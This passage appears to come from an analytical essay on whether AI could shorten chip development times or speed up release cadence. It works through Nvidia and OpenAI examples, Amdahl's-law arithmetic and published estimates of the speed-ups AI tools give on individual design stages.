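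A company that releases chips often can also use new manufacturing processes and memory sooner. For example, customers received the H200 about seven months before Blackwell, which uses the same newer type of memory. IFP reports that the newer memory gave the H200 40% more memory bandwidth than the H100, and that Nvidia claimed up to twice the speed when running language models.

Customers can switch to such an upgrade quickly. Epoch estimates that Blackwell Ultra made up two thirds of Blackwell sales by the quarter ending in October 2025, the quarter after it first shipped. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported that Blackwell Ultra supplied most of the computing power Nvidia was selling. When Epoch published that data in January 2026, the H100 had fallen below 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents,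 Epoch AI finds* (2026).

Frequent releases may also make hardware go out of date sooner. IFP says that recent chip generations have stayed in use for training AI developers' most advanced models for about four years on average, and it expects Nvidia's faster schedule to shorten that period. But IFP assumes a new generation every year, and Nvidia's new architectures arrive less often than that, so the effect may be smaller than IFP expects.

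A failed program also causes less delay when the next one is close behind. Suppose one program in five fails at the end, and each successful one takes three years and doubles the AI's design ability. A company that runs one program at a time loses three years to each failure because it has to start again. Its loop takes 3.75 years on average, and design ability grows by 20% a year. A company that starts a program every year loses only one year, because the next chip is already two years into development. Its loop takes 3.25 years on average, and design ability grows by 24% a year.

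With no failures, both companies would grow by 26% a year. A faster cadence can therefore speed up the loop by reducing the time lost to failures, but it can't raise growth above the limit set by development time.

More programs also give a company more chances to find a very good design. Suppose a new chip is equally likely to multiply design ability by 1.5 or by 2.5. If the company runs one three-year program at a time, ability grows by about 25% a year in the long run. If three teams start on the same day and the company builds on the best result, at least one achieves the larger gain seven times out of eight, and growth rises to about 33% a year. This works only if the teams try different ideas, since three teams that make the same mistake will all get the smaller gain.

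The 33% depends on the three programs starting together, so the company would release its chips in groups every three years. If it staggered the programs to ship a chip every year, it would have to wait two more years to compare all three results. It could avoid the wait by basing each new design on the best chip so far, but it would then have fewer results to choose from.

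## If AI sped up chip design, which would change first, the rhythm or the development time?

The rhythm could change first if AI mainly saves labour, because a company could use the freed engineers to run more programs at once. Development time falls only if AI shortens the stages that hold up the rest of the program. Most AI design tools that chip companies have described save labour or computing time on particular tasks, and the companies have not published a measured saving for a whole program.

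### Improving chips already in development

When better AI designers become available, a chip company already has several programs under way, and it can apply to each one any improvement that still fits its stage. The first gains can therefore reach customers in less than a full development time, though they are usually smaller because less can change as a program goes on. An idea that needs a new architecture can still take years to reach customers.

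Chip projects already in logic or physical design are too far along for a new memory system but can still use smaller circuits and better layouts. OpenAI claims that AI reduced the area of two important blocks in its first chip by 8% and 10% (Shan, Xie and Nanos, *OpenAI Jalapeño*, 2026). If the two blocks together filled half the chip, this would free 4–5% of its area. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said AI had found circuits 20% or 30% better than human designs, according to Tom's Hardware. One of them, a 64-bit adder, takes up 25% less area (*How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*). An adder is a very small part of a processor, so the saving across the whole chip is much smaller.

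Companies already use AI for late improvements of this kind. Tom's Hardware reports that three generations of Google's in-house AI chip, the TPU, have used layouts from AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind AI system. Chip companies have taped out more than 100 production designs with DSO.ai, a Synopsys tool that searches for better design settings.

Improving the silicon after tape-out requires a new stepping. Shan and colleagues report that the second stepping of OpenAI's Jalapeño delivers about 25% more performance per watt than the first. OpenAI taped out the chip in November 2025, and the new stepping was still in the factory in August 2026. It is unclear how much of the 25% gain came from AI.

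Software can improve even after a chip is in the data centre. AI can now write some *kernels*, the short programs that each carry out one operation on an accelerator. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) claims that AI-written code for selected parts of one language model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. If those parts took half the running time, the whole model would run about 20–29% faster. At some settings, Shan and colleagues saw Jalapeño's throughput more than double in under two weeks. Gains this large are easier to get on a new chip, whose software is immature, and they shrink as the code approaches the hardware's limits.

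These improvements are useful, and AI could make many of them at once. But a new architecture can bring a much larger gain. Rubin, for example, more than tripled the four-bit speed of the previous chip. To make that large a difference, AI would have to influence such a program from an early stage.

### Designing ten times faster

Suppose a company takes 24 months to design each chip and another 12 months for *silicon work* (everything from tape-out to first volume shipment). It releases one chip a year. It has three programs under way, started 0, 12 and 24 months ago, when AI suddenly makes all design work ten times faster.

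| Chip | Age today | Design work left | Ships without AI | Ships with AI | Total development time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 months | None | Month 12 | Month 12 | 36 months |
| B | 12 months | 1.2 months instead of 12 | Month 24 | Month 13.2 | 25.2 months |
| C | 0 months | 2.4 months instead of 24 | Month 36 | Month 14.4 | 14.4 months |

The rhythm and the development time both change with chip B. Customers notice nothing for a year, because chip A was already at the factory, and then three chips arrive in about ten weeks, a burst that happens only once.

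Few customers would buy A or B if C were about to replace them, and computer makers would struggle to test a new server for each chip. The company would probably cancel B and move its best features into C. It could also return to its yearly rhythm by shipping the next chip in month 24. Since a program now takes only 14.4 months, the architects could wait until month 9.6 to start that chip and use what they had learned by then.

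If the company then keeps releasing one chip a year, its release schedule stays the same, but the average number of programs in development falls from 3 to 1.2. The average wait from a new idea to a shipped chip falls from 42 months to 20.4. The company can now use customers' experience with chip n to plan its successors as early as chip n + 2, rather than chip n + 3.

The burst also depends on spare capacity after tape-out. Normally, this company has one chip in silicon work at a time. With AI, it has three from month 2.4 to month 12. If its test engineers and equipment can handle only one, B has to wait for A, and C for B. The three chips then ship in months 12, 24 and 36, as they would have without AI. The designers can keep improving B and C while they wait to tape them out.

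A uniform tenfold gain is also unlikely. *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer architecture, states that speeding up one part of a job can save no more time than that part used to take. Suppose verification takes 12 of the 24 design months, and AI makes it only twice as fast but the other design work ten times faster. Design then takes 7.2 months (6 + 1.2) and the whole program takes 19.2. *Design Conductor* cites the same law to argue that an AI design agent has to cover every step up to a tape-out-ready layout.

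Once design takes 2.4 months, silicon work makes up 83% of development time. Halving design time again would save only 1.2 months, while cutting silicon work by a quarter would save three months. In *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline*, Negele examined the steps from tape-out to mass production on existing process nodes and found that companies could probably speed them up further by spending more than is currently economical. Companies might well spend that much if chips were valuable enough during a takeoff.

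### Labour saved and calendar time saved

Nvidia's conversion of its cell library shows why savings in elapsed time and labor have to be counted separately. A program called NVCell now converts the library's 2,500 to 3,000 circuits overnight. The job used to take eight people ten months, or "80 person months", as PC Gamer quotes Dally.

The labour saving is small compared with the work on a whole chip. 80 person-months would be 1.3% of the 500 person-years, or 6,000 person-months, in the earlier example. Whether the chip is finished sooner depends on whether other work was waiting for the library. If engineers began converting the library in month 0 and didn't need it for physical design until month 15, converting it overnight would not bring the chip forward.

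Verification is more likely to delay the program. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia uses AI in verification but still has to emulate its designs and run experiments to check that they work. Nvidia says that two widely used verification tools run up to 1.5 times as fast on selected tasks with its new Vera processor. If engineers spend nine months of a program waiting for such tools, a 1.5-fold speed-up saves at most three months. It saves less if they can do other work while they wait.

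*How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* dates NVCell to 2021, the circuit designer PrefixRL to 2022, and ChipNeMo, a language model that answers engineers' questions, to 2023. Nvidia therefore had early versions of all three by June 2024, when Rubin was in development, and Rubin still took at least 26 months. It might have taken longer without the tools, but they were not enough for Nvidia to develop a new architecture in a year.

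Companies can also use the time they save to make a better chip. AMD's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design* describes AI that sorts and groups problems so that teams can fix more of them "in a given cycle", and presents this as improving both quality and productivity. A team with a fixed launch date has little reason to finish verification in 11 months instead of 12 if it can use the last month to run more tests. If it saved six months, it would have a much stronger reason to release the chip earlier.

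If AI saves labour without shortening any stage, the rhythm can change while development time stays the same. The company in the earlier example has 500 engineers, runs three programs and releases a chip every year. If AI halves the number of people needed at every stage, the same engineers can run six programs at once, each still taking 36 months, and release a chip every six months, as long as the test laboratory and other shared resources can handle the extra work.

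### Estimates for whole programs

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it takes roughly 18 months to get from deciding to build a chip to handing the design to TSMC, which then takes four months to make it. He estimated that the design work takes 150 people 12 to 18 months. Fabrication takes three to five months on the most advanced nodes, and it is getting longer because newer chips have more layers of metal wiring.

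Dean wants a few people to do the design work using a highly automated search process, so that fabrication becomes the longest stage. By his figures, a tenfold speed-up in design would cut the total time from 22 months to 5.8. He said architects could then plan for the AI models expected in six to nine months, rather than in two to two and a half years.

Dean's four months cover only fabrication. Rubin took about 12 months from tape-out to first shipments, including testing and preparation for volume production. If that stage takes 12 months, the same tenfold speed-up in design cuts the total from 30 months to 13.8. Google may need less time than a company preparing dozens of customers, because it installs many of its chips in its own data centres. Dean also suggested designing the hardware so that Google could plug finished chips straight into an existing system. Both of his future figures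 are hopes for a process that Google had not yet built.

OpenAI's Jalapeño is the best-documented case of an AI-assisted chip. OpenAI says AI made the nine-month design period possible by exploring designs and shortening the cycles of design, measurement and verification. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024. Both figures can be true if the nine months began around February 2025, after OpenAI had assembled a team and done some early design work.

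| Event | Date | Months since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and design work begin | Mid-2024 | 0 |
| Nine-month period begins, if it ended at tape-out | About February 2025 | 7 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 | 16 |
| First detailed results, from engineering samples | August 2026 | 25 |
| First deployment, as planned in August 2026 | End of 2026 | 29 |
| Most of the planned production | End of 2027 | 41 |

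Sixteen months is fast for a company's first chip. It is well below HotHardware's figure of two to three years from concept to tape-out, but only two months shorter than Dean's estimate for an ordinary Google chip. The time after tape-out doesn't look unusual. If OpenAI starts deploying Jalapeño at the end of 2026, that will be about 13 months after tape-out. Shan and colleagues report that Rubin reached the same milestone, tape-out of the complete package, in October 2025, and Nvidia shipped its first racks for revenue ten months later. A new company may need extra time to prepare its first chip for production, so the comparison is weak evidence of AI's effect on this stage.

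It is also unclear how many of the months saved before tape-out were due to AI. Shan and colleagues consider the schedule evidence that AI is speeding up chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a strong team. In its original announcement, OpenAI partly credited Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon and close cooperation between hardware and software engineers. Futurum Group argues that the nine-month figure depended on Broadcom's decade of work on packaging and its earlier custom chips. Nobody can separate these causes without comparing the chip to a similar one that the same companies designed without AI.

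Some AI agents now produce a complete design in days. In *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), an agent took 80 hours to design an accelerator for a method of compressing a language model's working memory. That figure covers only the design. According to the paper, faults can force a company to make new masks, so a chip designed quickly could still take a long time to develop if the first silicon doesn't work.

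Wang reviewed several large claims from companies that sell design software. Cadence reported productivity gains of up to tenfold in selected tasks. In another announcement, it said it had cut one validation loop from five weeks to under a day. Synopsys reported that it produced tested logic code up to 50 times faster in a demonstration. None of these figures measures the time saved on a whole chip. Wang also described a 40- to 60-fold speed-up in calculating masks, which did not make the factory's machines faster.

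To show how such gains might combine, Wang divides a program into stages and gives each a share of the original time and a speed-up. If w is a stage's share, s its speed-up and h the extra time spent on checking and integration, the new duration as a fraction of the old is:

R = h + the sum of w/s over all stages

Wang's middle scenario, for a custom chip taken through to testing of the finished silicon, uses these values:

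| Stage | Share of original time | Speed-up | Share after speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and logic code | 15% | 4 times | 3.8% |
| Verification and debugging | 35% | 2 times | 17.5% |
| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.25 times | 16% |
| Fabrication and assembly | 20% | 1.03 times | 19.4% |
| Testing and qualifying the silicon | 10% | 1.2 times | 8.3% |
| Extra checking and integration | None | None | 3% |

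The total time falls by 32%, so a 36-month program would take about 24.5 months. Wang's cautious scenario saves 14%, which would shorten the program to about 31 months, and the optimistic scenario saves 50%, which would shorten it to 18. Wang chose all the inputs as illustrations for roughly 2027 to 2031, so the results are not forecasts. They are useful mainly for showing that even the optimistic case, with logic code written eight times as fast and verification done four times as fast, only halves the total.

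AI could save more time by preventing repeat fabrication runs. Suppose 80% of a company's programs need a new stepping that delays them by six months, for an average delay of 4.8 months. If better verification halves that share, the average program gets 2.4 months shorter. Wang points out that a slower check before tape-out can therefore produce working silicon sooner. The low rate of first-silicon success in the 2024 industry survey suggests plenty of room for improvement.

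### A designer that thinks 100 times as fast

Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) uses interviews from a separate report on chip design to estimate the effect of a much more capable AI. The interviewees thought a specialised AI chip designer thinking 100 times as fast as humans might raise FLOP per dollar, the amount of computing a dollar buys, by 1.5 to 4 times over the next year. Forethought translates this into hardware progress two to four times as fast as usual. A "perfect" GPU design might raise FLOP per dollar by 10 to 100 times or more, which would mean progress 4 to 14 times as fast if it happened within two years.

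A designer thinking 100 times as fast therefore speeds up progress by a factor of four at most, which is plausible because thinking is only part of chip development. The figures are rough, however, and imply different rates of ordinary progress. If a 1.5-fold gain in a year is twice the usual pace, ordinary progress is about 22% a year (1.22 × 1.22 ≈ 1.5). If a fourfold gain in a year is four times the usual pace, ordinary progress is about 41%. At 41%, the lower estimate of a 1.5-fold gain would be hardly any faster than normal.

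Forethought also doesn't say whether the estimate's one-year period includes the "many months" it allows for getting new chip technology into production. If this silicon work takes 12 months, even a perfect design finished on the first day wouldn't start shipping until the end of the year. The 1.5- to 4-fold gain would then have to describe the designs that exist after a year, or depend on AI also shortening silicon work.

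If the 1.5- to 4-fold gain describes designs, and the best one tapes out at the end of the first year and ships a year later, customers get that gain after two years, an average of 1.22- to 2-fold a year. Smaller improvements to chips already in development could arrive sooner. Forethought calls the piece a rough research note and is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions, so the range is best used as a record of what some specialists considered possible.

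### Evidence that development time has fallen

The most direct evidence of shorter development time would be the dates when one company began defining, taped out and first shipped in volume each of several successive new architectures. The chips should be similar in ambition, and the dates should mark the same events for each. More frequent launches would not be enough, since a company can achieve them with extra teams and derivatives. If the time to tape-out fell from 24 months to 12 but the time to shipment fell only from 36 to 30, the company would have moved some of the delay into the work after tape-out.

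OpenAI's first two chips could provide such a comparison if the company published when work on the second began. In August 2026, OpenAI described the second chip as "deep in development" and the third as taking shape, so its programs already overlap. If the second chip arrives in 2028, as HotHardware reported, it will have been in development for at least 16 months, and probably much longer.

The ideas in a chip can also indicate how long it took to develop. Apple's first chip designed for the transformer architecture came 41 months after the architecture was published. If a company sold a chip whose microarchitecture depended on an idea its engineers had first learned of 15 months earlier, most of the work on that chip must have taken less than 15 months. The idea would have to affect the basic design, because engineers can add a better circuit or change the software much later in development.

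The quality of the finished chips has to stay the same too. A company can tape out sooner by testing less, but then lose the time it saved to extra steppings or ship faulty chips to customers. Wang recommends holding the acceptance requirements constant and reporting human effort, computing costs, missed defects and extra steppings. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of AI agents for chip design, recommends that tests of these agents report the time to a result as well as the cost of running the model. Measuring elapsed time on single tasks would help, but it wouldn't show whether the rest of the program was waiting for those tasks.

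The first programs to finish will probably make development times look shorter than they are. Of the chips that companies start designing in 2026, those that take 18 months will ship by mid-2028, while those that take 36 months won't ship until 2029. An average of finished programs taken in 2028 will therefore leave out the slow ones.
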